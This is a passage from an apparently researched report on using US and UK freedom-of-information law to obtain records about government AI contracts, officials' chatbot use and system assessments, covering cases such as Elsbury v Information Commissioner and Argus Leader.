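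The IRS called its release an interim response and said it would explain American Oversight's appeal rights when it finished responding, which could have delayed any challenge to the redactions indefinitely. But because the agencies had missed their deadlines, the group could sue without waiting for an internal appeal.

The case has moved slowly since. In June the Social Security Administration asked the court to dismiss the claim against it, arguing that the Act does not let a court override its decisions on fees, as Briseño (2026) reported in *SSA Says Court Has No Jurisdiction Over FOIA Fee Dispute*. The agency withdrew the motion on 17 September, so Judge Reggie Walton never ruled on the point. The docket published with Gibson's *American Oversight v. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* (2026) shows that Walton told the parties in October to propose a timetable for their written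 arguments and issued a further scheduling order on 6 November. By mid-November Walton had not decided whether any agency had searched properly or had withheld anything unlawfully.

Contract documents can still be revealing. The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump’s IRS Conduct “Massive-Scale” Data Mining* (2026) draws on IRS documents that American Oversight obtained. The documents indicate that the IRS has paid Palantir more than $130 million for a system its criminal investigators have used since 2018. The system searches tax returns, bank statements and health insurance data, and maps the calls, texts and emails between people. A month later, 404 Media published five more documents, which it had obtained through its own request. Its article *Here is the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS* describes a plan to use Palantir's Foundry software to make IRS data available to any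 app the agency chooses. According to one document, investigators kept case files in folders on their own computers and in locked filing cabinets.

These passages describe what the government wanted to buy. An agency usually writes such descriptions itself, and a supplier has little reason to hide them. Neither article mentions any test of how often the software's leads are right.

### The OneGov agreements

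The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for the rest of the federal government. Under its OneGov initiative, it negotiates a single price for software that many agencies use. In August 2025 it announced that each agency could use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1 (GSA, 2025). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar offer the same month, and other companies offered lower prices. The prices and end dates are on public web pages, mainly GSA's *OneGov IT*, which listed 22 discounts in August 2026.

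| Supplier and product | Published price | Published end date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise (2025 offer) | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude (2025 offer) | $1 per agency or per user | 30 September 2026, later extended |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | 30 September 2026 |
| xAI, Grok for Government | $0.42 per organisation | 14 March 2027 |
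| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | 31 March 2027 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT models (2026 agreement) | No licence fee, 50% off usage | 31 December 2028 |

The Anthropic row has two prices because GSA published two. GSA's press release listed access "for $1 Per Agency", but its OneGov page listed $1 per user. An agency giving 50,000 staff access would pay $1 under the first price and $50,000 under the second. The OneGov page is probably a careless mistake, but only the agreement itself could confirm that.

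GSA's agreement with OpenAI, announced in September 2026, replaced the nominal price with a charge for use. It runs for 27 months from 1 October. Agencies pay half the normal rate for the text that the models process, with no minimum order. State, local and tribal governments can get the same terms. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) reports that the company has also waived its usual licence fee of $15 per user per month. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic followed in October with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase.

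Anyone can find the headline price, the length of the deal, who is eligible and how to order without making a freedom of information request. The full terms are harder to get because GSA keeps the details of each agreement in a discount sheet that only authenticated government users can download. The sheet may specify whether the government's price would rise if OpenAI raised its normal rate in 2027, which the press releases don't cover.

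Some of the security conditions are public. The reseller Carahsoft advertised the first OpenAI deal as keeping data in the United States. Fox Business' *Trump admin partners with OpenAI to equip federal employees*, based on a document outlining the second deal, reports that the deal restricts use to systems authorised under FedRAMP, the government's security scheme for cloud services. GSA announced only that the discount covers models "including those in FedRAMP-authorized environments", which could mean that agencies may use others too. A copy of the contract would clear up this discrepancy.

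OpenAI has stated publicly that it does not train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise customers' inputs or outputs. The statement does not cover how long the company keeps the data, which of its staff can read it, or what the government can do if the company breaks the promise.

GSA's standard clause on AI may fill some of these gaps. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June 2026 draft would have required contractors to tell the government which language models they used, report any incident affecting government data within 72 hours, and give 30 days' notice of important changes. GSA issued a final version on 1 October as a departure from its normal purchasing rules, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives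 its effective date as 19 October, more than two weeks after the OpenAI agreement was due to start. GSA says that the agreement includes its "AI terms and conditions", but does not say which version.

The clause helps requesters because, like the reporting duties in the NHS contract, it requires the supplier to give reports to the government. The US Act, like the British one, does not cover records that a company keeps for itself. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that research data belonging to a privately run, federally funded group were not agency records, because no agency had obtained them. Requesters therefore cannot obtain a supplier's internal tests of its model unless the supplier gives them to the government under the contract.

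Very cheap deals are also harder to trace. Agencies generally don't have to report purchases below the "micro-purchase" threshold of several thousand dollars to the federal contracts database, so a $1 order may never appear there. Public entries for larger contracts are a useful starting point for records requests. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) asked the Department of Agriculture in July for records about Palantir and food-benefit fraud, it could point to specific awards on the website USAspending.

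Rivals' complaints are another source. Ask Sage, which sells access to several companies' models, filed two protests with the Government Accountability Office against the $1 deals. *Protest hits GSA's $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Wakeman, 2025) reports that Ask Sage's founder argued the deals broke security requirements, avoided competition and would lock agencies in. Thousands of state and local bodies can now join the OpenAI agreement, so many may come to hold copies of its terms. Each state has its own public records law, and some protect suppliers less than the federal Act does. If GSA refuses a request, the requester could reasonably try a state treasury or a city council.

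### Exemption 4 and the question of harm

A request for the full contract terms would probably run into Exemption 4, which protects confidential commercial information. Its current meaning comes from *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). In 2011 the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received through SNAP, the food-benefit programme. The lower courts ordered release, applying a 1974 test under which a company's information was normally confidential only if disclosure was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm.

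The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. Justice Gorsuch's opinion gave "confidential" its ordinary meaning. Information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether that assurance is required. Justice Breyer, writing for the other three justices, would still have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

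The Justice Department's guidance after the ruling accepts that a company can't expect confidentiality if the agency indicated, when it received the information, that it would publish it. GSA could therefore open future OneGov agreements to disclosure by telling suppliers in advance that it will post the terms online, as it has in effect already done for prices.

The ruling did not settle whether agencies must still show harm under the foreseeable-harm rule of 2016. That rule requires harm to an interest the exemption protects, and courts have disagreed about what that interest is. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense* (2019), a federal judge in California held that the interest is confidentiality itself. On that view, any release causes the harm, and the 2016 rule adds nothing. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. Customs and Border Protection* (2019), a judge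 in Washington, DC, held that the agency must explain how release would damage the company's economic or business interests.

A federal appeals court has since adopted the second view. Charles Seife, a science journalist, had asked the Food and Drug Administration for records about its approval of a muscular dystrophy drug. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that Exemption 4 protects a company's commercial and financial interests, so the agency has to foresee harm to those interests. Seife still lost, because the agency and the manufacturer had explained how competitors could use the withheld trial details. The case is a fair guide to what might happen if someone requested a developer's test data on an AI model, because it involved a company's evidence about its own product, held by a regulator and of obvious public interest, and a specific account of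 competitive harm was enough to keep that evidence secret.

Agencies can also argue that they need not show harm because another law, the Trade Secrets Act, already forbids disclosure. The Act makes it a crime for federal employees to release much confidential business information without legal authority, and courts have read it as covering roughly the same information as Exemption 4. If the argument is right, the 2016 rule has almost no effect on commercial information. It seems unlikely that Congress meant to exclude a whole exemption from the rule so indirectly, but the Supreme Court has not resolved the point.

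The choice of rule would affect what a OneGov request could obtain. Suppose OpenAI objects to releasing a table of volume discounts and a clause on how long it keeps prompts. Competitors could use the discounts in the next negotiation, so the table would probably stay secret under either rule. The retention clause's value to a rival is much less obvious, so a court that requires harm might well order its release.

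Exemption 4 also covers only information that is itself commercial. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023), the Bureau of Prisons had withheld the names of companies that supplied a drug for executions, along with contract details that might identify them. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a name does not become commercial merely because publicity could cost the company business, and sent the case back for the bureau to justify its redactions. A supplier's fear of bad publicity is therefore not enough to make information exempt, though a product's accuracy figure could easily count as commercial in its own right.

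The exemption also doesn't protect text the government wrote, because the information must come from a person outside the government. GSA would therefore struggle to use it to withhold its own standard security terms.

### How suppliers can block a release

A supplier can contest the release of its secrets itself. A 1987 executive order normally requires an agency that receives a request for confidential commercial information to notify the company and consider its objections. If the agency decides to release the material anyway, it has to notify the company again, and the company can file a "reverse FOIA" suit to stop the release.

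The Supreme Court set the rules for these suits in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), after Chrysler tried to block the release of reports on its hiring of women and minorities. The Court held that the exemptions allow agencies to withhold information but don't require them to, so a company can't use the Act to prevent disclosure. But it can ask a court to review the decision under general administrative law, for example by arguing that release would breach the Trade Secrets Act.

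Suppliers have won court cases to keep their prices secret. In *Canadian Commercial Corp. v. Department of the Air Force* (2008), the Washington appeals court stopped the Air Force from releasing the individual prices in a contract for repairing aircraft engines. The case came before *Argus Leader*, so the supplier had to prove competitive harm. It did so by arguing that rivals could undercut it when the contract came up again. A supplier today would find the test easier to meet. In April 2026, Britain's ICO ordered NHS England to disclose Palantir's prices, but an American court might well have stopped an agency that wanted to release the same figures.

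Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can delay a release for months or years, and the risk of being sued gives officials a reason to redact whatever a supplier marks as confidential.

### Bids and prototypes

Two statutes protect what companies send in before a deal exists. Both work through Exemption 3, which covers information that another law keeps secret.

One statute, 41 U.S.C. 4702, forbids agencies to release proposals that contractors submit in response to a competitive solicitation. A parallel provision covers the Defense Department. The ban includes technical, management and cost proposals, has no time limit and requires no evidence of harm. Losing bids therefore stay secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the government chose the better system. The ban does not cover a winning proposal that the contract sets out or incorporates by reference. To withhold parts of that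 proposal, the agency has to use Exemption 4 and justify each redaction. Someone requesting an AI contract should therefore also request every document it incorporates, since a supplier's most specific promises about accuracy or security are often in its proposal.

This ban does not cover deals made without a competitive solicitation. If Ask Sage was right that GSA bypassed competition for the $1 agreements, the offers from OpenAI and Anthropic may be easier to obtain than ordinary bids.

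The other statute concerns "other transaction" agreements, flexible contracts that the Defense Department uses for research and prototypes and that are exempt from most purchasing rules. Under 10 U.S.C. 4021, nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to compel release of a company's proposal and supporting documents, or of business plans and technical information it submitted in confidence, for five years after the department receives them. The protection applies whether or not the bidding was competitive and whether or not the company won.

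At least two prominent AI deals took this form. The Pentagon's contract notice of June 2025 describes its $200 million award to OpenAI as a prototype other transaction agreement, and Anthropic described its own award in the same terms the following month. Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) mentions that Google and xAI also received awards in that round. These awards had the same ceiling and came from the same Pentagon office, so they probably took the same form, but a requester should check the award notice first.

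For OpenAI, the five years will run until about the middle of 2030, when the technical material will be mostly of historical interest because models are replaced so quickly. The statute does not cover the signed agreement or the department's own reports on how a prototype performed. These are better targets for requests, although classification and Exemption 4 could still keep much of them back. They may also matter for longer than the prototype does, since the department can follow a successful prototype with a production contract without holding a new competition. These purchases are separate from the agreements CAISI makes with developers to test models for safety.

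### Two earlier tests

Researchers tried to get records about government algorithms well before the current deals. Law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 requests to public bodies in 23 states and published the results in *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018). They asked about six kinds of predictive program, including ones that scored defendants' risk before trial, forecast where crime would occur and flagged children at risk of abuse.

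Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both the actual predictive rules and a substantial account of how its developers had built them, largely because it had commissioned its tool from academics and wanted the public to understand it. Some courts replied that their agreements with the foundation behind a pretrial risk score barred them from disclosing anything about it. Brauneis and Goodman identified three obstacles to disclosure: suppliers' trade secrecy, contracts in which governments had not insisted on disclosure, and records that many governments had never created. Reforming the exemptions would not help where a public body never asked for a validation study, because it has nothing to release.

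The requests were made under state laws, so their results don't directly predict how a federal agency would respond. But missing records are a problem everywhere and the best argument for reporting requirements like those in GSA's draft clause.

In June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked the New York City Police Department for records about predictive policing, which uses past crime data to forecast where crimes will happen. The department had tried products from three companies before building its own system. It refused most of the request, citing trade secrets and the need to protect police methods, among other grounds. The center sued, and in December 2017 a state trial judge ordered the department to release some of the records, including correspondence with the companies, summaries of results from the product trials, and forecasts at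 least six months old.

*Brennan Center v. New York City Police Department* is one of the few American rulings on records of a government's test of predictive software, and it favoured disclosure. It is a trial court decision under New York law, so it does not bind federal judges. Limiting disclosure to forecasts at least six months old is a sensible compromise that other courts could adopt, because forecasts that old are of little use to burglars but still let researchers check the system's accuracy and see which neighbourhoods it flagged.

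Since then, governments have started to publish more about which systems they use. A 2020 executive order required most federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, and Congress passed a similar requirement in 2022. New York's city council passed a law in 2020 that requires the police to publish a policy for each surveillance technology. Requesters today are more likely to know which systems to ask about than Brauneis and Goodman were. But the lists contain little evidence of how well the systems work, and the federal ones leave out most defence and intelligence uses.

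### Suits over officials' own use of AI

Democracy Forward, a legal group that often challenges the Trump administration, has sued GSA, the Office of Personnel Management, the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and the Office of Management and Budget. It wants the inputs and outputs of AI systems that agencies used to analyse public comments and to repeal or rewrite regulations, along with the instructions that staff received. The agencies had acknowledged its requests but supplied no records. The group learned of GSA's central role partly from records it obtained through an earlier request.

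In the second suit, The War Horse, a nonprofit news organisation that covers the military, is seeking Pentagon records of how the defence secretary and other senior officials use generative AI. It requested the records on 31 July 2026 and sued on 15 September, a little over two weeks after the 20-working-day deadline. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) says the aim is to find out whether officials are putting classified information into commercial systems. Neither suit appears to have produced a ruling yet. A third suit, reported in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, seeks records of the White House's review of frontier models.

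Exemption 4 should matter less in the first two cases, because an official's prompt is not a supplier's secret. The agencies are more likely to rely on Exemption 5 and argue that a chatbot prompt, like a rough draft, is part of an official's thinking before a decision. That argument looks strong for exchanges where an official tries out ideas, but it is weaker for an output that an agency adopted as its reason for repealing a rule, since the exemption does not normally protect the reasoning behind a final decision. At the Pentagon, Exemption 1 would cover properly classified prompts, so The War Horse could get only the least sensitive material and little evidence on the question it set out to answer.

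If a chat is stored only on a supplier's servers, the agency may say that it has no record to search. The draft GSA clause counted both inputs and outputs as government data. A contract on those terms would make it hard for an agency to argue that its officials' chats belong to someone else, which would help requesters as long as the chats had not been deleted.

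## HMRC's refusal to say whether it used AI on tax claims

Tom Elsbury founded a business that helps companies claim research and development (R&D) tax relief, which cuts a company's tax bill or pays it cash for work on new science and technology. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, checks the claims. Companies and advisers had shown Elsbury HMRC letters that contained American spellings, em dashes, and convincing arguments that did not fit the facts of the claim. Elsbury suspected HMRC staff were using AI to write the letters.

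On 14 December 2023 Elsbury asked HMRC how its R&D compliance team used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The request had six parts: what the models were for, how HMRC had chosen them and who supplied them, how it protected taxpayers' data, what studies there were of the models' accuracy and effects, what the rules on human oversight were, and what HMRC planned to do in future. Elsbury also wanted to know whether outside companies could train their models on R&D claims, which often describe inventions that a company has not yet made public.

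### How HMRC changed its answer

On 8 January 2024 HMRC confirmed that it held the information but refused to release it under section 31(1)(d), the part of the law enforcement exemption that covers the assessment and collection of tax. It repeated this in May after an internal review that took more than three months. In September, while the Information Commissioner was investigating, HMRC wrote that its answer had been wrong. It now wanted to neither confirm nor deny that it held the information, which section 31(3) allows if confirming or denying would itself be likely to harm tax collection.

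Refusing to confirm or deny protects a secret only if the authority does it whatever the truth is. If an authority says "no" when it has nothing, its refusal to comment reveals that it has something. The refusal also has to be the authority's first answer, and HMRC had already said yes twice.

The Commissioner nevertheless accepted the change. The ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), issued on 11 November, treated the earlier confirmation as a procedural breach and did not decide whether HMRC held anything beyond what it had published.

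HMRC argued that either answer would help people making fraudulent claims. The Commissioner agreed that a yes would encourage them to look for ways round HMRC's checks, and that a no would suggest they did not need to. Leaving them unsure was "a powerful deterrent". The Commissioner also accepted that harm was more likely than not, the higher of the two levels of likelihood in the *Hogan* test. HMRC had supplied more detailed arguments in confidence, so Elsbury could not answer them.

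HMRC's case has a weakness that is apparent even without seeing those arguments. Confirming that it held information would not have confirmed that it used AI. The request would have covered a rule forbidding staff to use ChatGPT, or a privacy assessment of a tool that HMRC never bought. Fraudsters would also learn little from hearing that a chatbot drafts letters. HMRC's argument would be stronger against a request about how it scores claims for risk, but HMRC has discussed that subject openly. Cattell (2025), in *HMRC’s plans for AI*, reports that HMRC told a conference that it uses AI to spot anomalies and produce predictive risk scores. HMRC has also confirmed that it uses AI to monitor suspects' social media posts in criminal investigations, according to the BBC's *HMRC using AI to scour suspected tax cheats' social media*. Statements made after January 2024 could not affect the legal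 test in Elsbury's case, but they make it harder to believe that uncertainty about AI deters much fraud.

### Why the tribunal disagreed

Elsbury appealed and appeared without a lawyer at a video hearing on 27 June 2025. The Commissioner relied on written arguments and sent nobody. HMRC was not a party. The First-tier Tribunal allowed the appeal on 2 August in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025).

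The panel found that HMRC had supplied arguments but no evidence. It agreed with Elsbury that nobody had shown how an answer would cause the harm HMRC feared, though it gave its detailed reasons in a confidential annex. It called HMRC's change of position "untenable" and compared it to "trying to force the genie back in its bottle".

Either ground would have decided the appeal, but the panel also weighed the public interest in case it was wrong about them. Both sides accepted that the public has an interest in knowing how government uses AI and in protecting public money from fraud, but they disagreed about which mattered more here.

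Much of Elsbury's evidence was about trust. Elsbury told the panel that HMRC used to challenge 2–5% of claims and now challenged about 20%. Some small companies had chosen to repay £5,000 to £10,000 of relief, with interest, because answering HMRC's letters would take too much time and money. Claims had fallen from 80,000–90,000 a year to 66,000 in 2022–23. The panel thought it plausible that the fall was due as much to honest claimants being discouraged as to fraudsters being deterred. It also thought HMRC's silence reinforced the belief that officers were using AI, perhaps without permission, and so worked against a relief meant to encourage research.

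This evidence was fairly thin because it came from one adviser with a commercial interest in the relief, and tougher checks could have deterred companies regardless of who wrote the letters. But nobody challenged it, and HMRC had offered no evidence of its own.

The panel also noticed a contradiction. HMRC had argued that published information already met the need for transparency, but the Commissioner had defended HMRC's silence by arguing that nothing public showed whether this particular team used AI. If so, the published information could hardly have satisfied people who wanted to know. The Commissioner's notice links to one example of that information, an HMRC blog post from July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT was released.

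The public interest had to be weighed as it stood on 8 January 2024, when HMRC first refused the request. This was awkward for HMRC, because on that day it had been willing to say that it held the information.

### What HMRC had to do, and what it answered

The tribunal gave HMRC 35 working days to state, for each of the six parts of the request, whether it had held the information, but did not order it to release any. Where HMRC had held the information, it could either supply it or formally refuse and give its grounds. HMRC could therefore have returned to its original position and withheld everything under section 31(1)(d), and Elsbury would have had to challenge that refusal from the beginning.

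Some accounts overstated the ruling. *AI in HMRC* (Shirley, 2025), an article for the accountancy firm Crowe, said the tribunal had "revealed" HMRC's use of AI to assess and reject claims. (The article discloses that AI generated its opening paragraphs.) The headline of City AM's *HMRC must disclose AI involvement in tax decisions* also went further than the order. The confusion is understandable, because the panel did find that HMRC's letters indicated "use of AI". But that finding concerned the letters and rested on Elsbury's unchallenged evidence, and the panel did not find that AI had decided any claim. *HMRC now required to disclose whether AI was used* (Hussey, 2025) described the ruling accurately.

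The Commissioner said it respected the ruling and would not appeal, City AM reported. HMRC had to answer by 18 September 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *When tax meets automation*.

According to Cattell, the Financial Times saw HMRC's response and reported that HMRC denied its R&D team used generative AI in its work on claims. HMRC added that the technology "was not approved for use in generating taxpayer letters". HMRC had told the Commissioner that this answer would help fraudsters, but gave it at least 20 months after it could first have done so.

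HMRC's denial does not settle the suspicion that prompted the request, because staff can use tools their employer has not approved. The Financial Times reported suggestions that some caseworkers had done so. *What's the issue with HMRC's use of AI* (2025), by the accountancy firm Monahans, repeats claims by unnamed whistleblowers that some staff used language models and have since stopped, but it gives no evidence for them. Hussey notes that HMRC gave no details of how it limits informal use.

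No further complaint or appeal appears to have followed. A new request could test the denial by asking for the instructions HMRC gave staff about chatbots, the number of investigations into unauthorised use, and any policy on blocking chatbot websites on work computers. HMRC would find it hard to argue that releasing these records would help anyone cheat on their taxes.

### Ministers' ChatGPT records

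While Elsbury was waiting for a hearing, the magazine New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, in less than two months. Kyle had said publicly that he used the chatbot for work. On 14 January 2025 his department, DSIT, received a request for a full export of his chat history.

In *Export of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), DSIT refused the request on grounds of cost. It explained that the export contained a data file that staff would have to convert into readable form, and that it mixed personal chats with official ones. Only the official chats counted as information the department held, and separating them in that file would exceed the cost limit. DSIT suggested asking instead for a plain text copy of the prompts and responses from Kyle's official work, which it could extract from another file within the limit.

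A request in those words arrived the same day, 11 February, and DSIT released the text a month later in *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). The requester got the conversations but had to give up the technical data about how Kyle used the account. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts would reach a wide audience, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*.

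The original requester had argued that the chats were covered even if the account was Kyle's own. The department separated the chats by whether they concerned official business, which supports this argument. This matters for AI records because officials can easily open a chatbot account without telling anyone.

On 14 March someone else asked for the official prompts that four other ministers in the department had given ChatGPT or any other generative AI system, along with the answers. DSIT (2025) confirmed that it held the information but refused under section 14, which lets an authority reject a vexatious request. A request can be vexatious purely because of the work it would cause, even if the requester has done nothing unreasonable.

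Authorities have a reason to prefer section 14 to the cost limit for this kind of request. The time needed to find and extract information counts towards the limit, but the time needed to read it and decide what is exempt does not. Under section 14, authorities can count all of this time, but the burden must be "grossly oppressive", and they have to weigh it against the value of the request. Under the Commissioner's guidance, an authority has a good case if the requester wants a lot of material, some of it may well be exempt, and the exempt parts are too scattered to isolate easily.

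DSIT claimed to meet all three conditions, but gave no figure for the number of prompts or the hours of work. Part of its explanation seems to belong to a different case. The letter refers to material unrelated to "Peter Kyle MP's ChatGPT history", although the request was about four other people. It also suggests narrowing the request to emails with a particular subject line, although nobody had asked for emails. On the same day, the department also refused a request for emails and messages about New Scientist's story (DSIT's *Emails and messages relating to a media query* (2025)), so an official may have copied the wording from one reply to the other. The Commissioner would have had good reason to question this refusal.

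The ministers' records may not have been very large. New Scientist reported that one of the four, Feryal Clark, had not used ChatGPT officially. The government also rejected New Scientist's own follow-up request as vexatious. A request for one minister's chats over one month would have been much harder to refuse as burdensome.

Two other requests that spring produced nothing new. One person asked for the official ChatGPT prompts of all the department's ministers, or only Kyle's if that would cost too much, and DSIT (2025) replied that the information was already accessible elsewhere. The department outright refused a request for chatbot records from ministers across government (DSIT, *Records of interactions with ChatGPT*, 2025).

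New Scientist's success in obtaining Kyle's chats was an important example, but it did not set a binding legal precedent, although the magazine has described it as a precedent. The department released the records voluntarily, which does not bind it or anyone else, and no tribunal had to decide whether the chats were covered by freedom of information law.

### The Commissioner's guidance on prompts

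The ICO has since taken a clear position on that question in guidance it announced on 6 May 2026 (*New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026). Most of the guidance, *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, is about requests that people write with chatbots, but it also covers officials' own chats with AI tools. If staff use AI for work, both what they type and what the system generates are subject to the Act. If the tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search the tool when a request covers those conversations. An authority can't withhold an output merely because it is wrong, though it can explain its doubts about accuracy when it releases the text.

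The guidance makes it hard for British authorities to argue, as US agencies may, that they need not search chats stored only on a supplier's servers. A tribunal could disagree with the regulator's reading of the Act, but that reading fits the Act's broad definition of recorded information.

Deletion is a bigger problem, because requesters can't get a chat that was properly deleted before they asked for it. The ICO tells authorities to move official AI records into their own filing systems and set suitable retention periods. Requests for large collections of chats may also fail under section 14, since officials might paste personal details, legal advice and draft policy into the same conversation.

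HMRC now has far more of these records than when Elsbury wrote to it. It has given staff 29,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant (Horton, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*, April 2026). A request for everything staff have typed into Copilot would fail, but a request for the rules on using it in tax enquiries, or for an evaluation of its accuracy, would have a much better chance.

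### How far the Elsbury ruling reaches

The Commissioner and later First-tier panels do not have to follow *Elsbury*. A First-tier decision can become influential if a higher court adopts its reasoning, as happened with section 14. In 2012 a First-tier panel ruled that burden alone could make a request vexatious. The Upper Tribunal took the same view in 2018, in *Cabinet Office v Information Commissioner and Ashton*, so DSIT could cite binding authority when it refused the request for four ministers' chats. No higher court has endorsed *Elsbury*, and the Upper Tribunal had no chance to do so because nobody appealed.

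The facts were also unusually favourable to Elsbury. HMRC twice confirmed that it held the information before refusing to say whether it did, and few authorities will do that. A department would have a better chance of winning if it refused to confirm or deny from the start and sent an official to the hearing to explain how fraudsters would use the answer. The Home Office, which has tested AI in asylum cases, could make a similar argument about people trying to get round its checks.

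The panel's demand for evidence should apply in other cases too, because it does not depend on *Elsbury*. The Court of Appeal approved the *Hogan* test in 2016, so every authority that relies on section 31 has to show a real link between disclosure and harm. The panel gave its detailed reasons for finding no such link in an annex, which the First-tier Tribunal ordered to stay confidential for 35 days, or until any appeal had ended. That restriction has presumably expired, and the reasons would be useful to other requesters, so it would be worth asking the tribunal for a copy.

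HMRC also has a stronger defence for some of its records. In the Upper Tribunal's *Gordon v (1) Information Commissioner and (2) HM Revenue & Customs* (2025), the judge interpreted a 2005 law's ban on disclosing HMRC information as covering more than the information HMRC has a duty to keep confidential for taxpayers. The absolute exemption that follows from the ban under section 44 is equally broad. That decision binds First-tier panels, so a request about how HMRC uses AI is more likely to succeed if it doesn't ask for material about identifiable companies' claims.

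The Commissioner has continued to accept HMRC's arguments about fraud. In July 2026, the ICO's *HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC)* (2026) upheld another refusal under section 31(1)(d) to release information about R&D claims. That case was not about AI, and HMRC had admitted holding some of the information, so the decision does not contradict *Elsbury*. The ICO's *HM Revenue and Customs* (2024) had also backed HMRC over R&D claims in April 2024, but the First-tier Tribunal later allowed part of that requester's appeal. Requesters refused by HMRC on these grounds may therefore do better at the tribunal than with the Commissioner.

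## Reviews of government computer systems, from identity cards to AI in asylum cases

HMRC eventually refused to say whether it held any assessment of AI. More often, a department admits that it has assessed a system, and the dispute is over whether the public can read the assessment. Departments usually argue that officials will stop being frank if the public might see their comments, which lawyers call the "chilling effect". For a decade, tribunals considered that claim in cases about reviews of large computer projects, and mostly found it exaggerated. The Commissioner has recently been more willing to accept secrecy for assessments of AI and facial recognition.

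### The identity card reviews

In the early 2000s the Home Office was planning a national identity card, backed by a central register and biometric checks. The Office of Government Commerce (OGC), which tried to keep large government projects on time and within budget, carried out "Gateway reviews" of the programme in June 2003 and January 2004. In a Gateway review, three experienced outsiders typically spent four days interviewing people in confidence, then gave the official in charge a short, sometimes blunt report that did not attribute remarks to anyone. The official could correct factual errors but could not negotiate the recommendations.

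Mark Dziecielewski asked for both reviews on 1 January 2005, the day the public's right to information took effect. Mark Oaten, an MP, later asked only for their red, amber or green ratings. The OGC refused both requests, citing section 35 (policy-making) and section 33, which protects the work of bodies that audit or examine other public authorities. The Commissioner ordered disclosure in 2006, and the OGC appealed to the Information Tribunal.

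The OGC called seven witnesses and the Commissioner called none. The tribunal's first decision, attached to the High Court's *Office of Government Commerce v Information Commissioner* (2008), lists 14 kinds of harm that the OGC predicted. Junior staff would avoid criticising their superiors, and ministers would avoid admitting doubts about their own policies. Reviewers would write in vague official language or pass on sensitive points orally. Managers would delay reviews until they expected a good rating. The OGC's lawyer argued that these harms were linked, so even a remote possibility of disclosure would set off all of them and ruin a process that had reportedly saved £1.5 billion between 2003 and 2005.

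The Commissioner's lawyer, Timothy Pitt-Payne, replied that junior officials worry most about their boss, who may recognise the source of a remark whether or not the report is published. Reviews were compulsory in central government, and refusing to take part was unlikely to help a civil servant's career. The OGC could also prevent much of the harm itself by keeping remarks anonymous and continuing to refuse to negotiate its findings.

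On 2 May 2007 the tribunal ruled against the OGC. It accepted that disclosure was likely to do some harm to the reviews but thought the OGC had overstated that harm. Evidence from the OGC's own witnesses helped persuade the tribunal. Bernard Herdan had successfully taken part in a review connected with the Olympic Games after the Commissioner had ruled for disclosure. Andrew Edwards, who had led many reviews, said he drafted his reports diplomatically in case they leaked. His evidence shows that reviewers could work with the risk of publicity, but also that the risk had led at least one of them to soften his wording.

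The OGC appealed again, and on 11 April 2008 Mr Justice Stanley Burnton quashed the tribunal's decision. The tribunal had relied on a parliamentary committee's opinion that the reviews were robust enough not to need this much secrecy. The Bill of Rights of 1689 bars courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, so the OGC could not safely argue that the committee was wrong. The judge held that using the committee's opinion was therefore unfair, and that the tribunal should have decided the case on its own evidence.

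Much of the rest of the judgment helps requesters. The judge rejected the OGC's argument that section 35 creates a presumption of secrecy, and held that the tribunal could disbelieve the OGC's witnesses even though nobody had testified against them. Tribunals accept that ministers and officials need a "safe space" to discuss options before they choose one. The judge found no legal error in the tribunal's reasoning that this mattered less by January 2005, because the government had decided to introduce identity cards and a bill was before Parliament, even though the bill left many details for later. The judge's comments on these points were not necessary to the result, so they don't strictly bind tribunals.

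The judge's main criticism was that the tribunal had not explained whether identity cards were a special case or whether Gateway reviews should generally be public. The OGC's fears were all about future reviews, and were much less serious if this release was exceptional.

The judge also corrected a second order, which required the OGC to disclose the number and seniority of the people interviewed. The reviews did not contain that information, and a tribunal cannot order an authority to supply information that nobody requested. Someone who wants a breakdown of an AI system's errors by nationality should therefore ask for it explicitly, and will not get it if the department has never recorded the nationalities.

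### What happened to frankness

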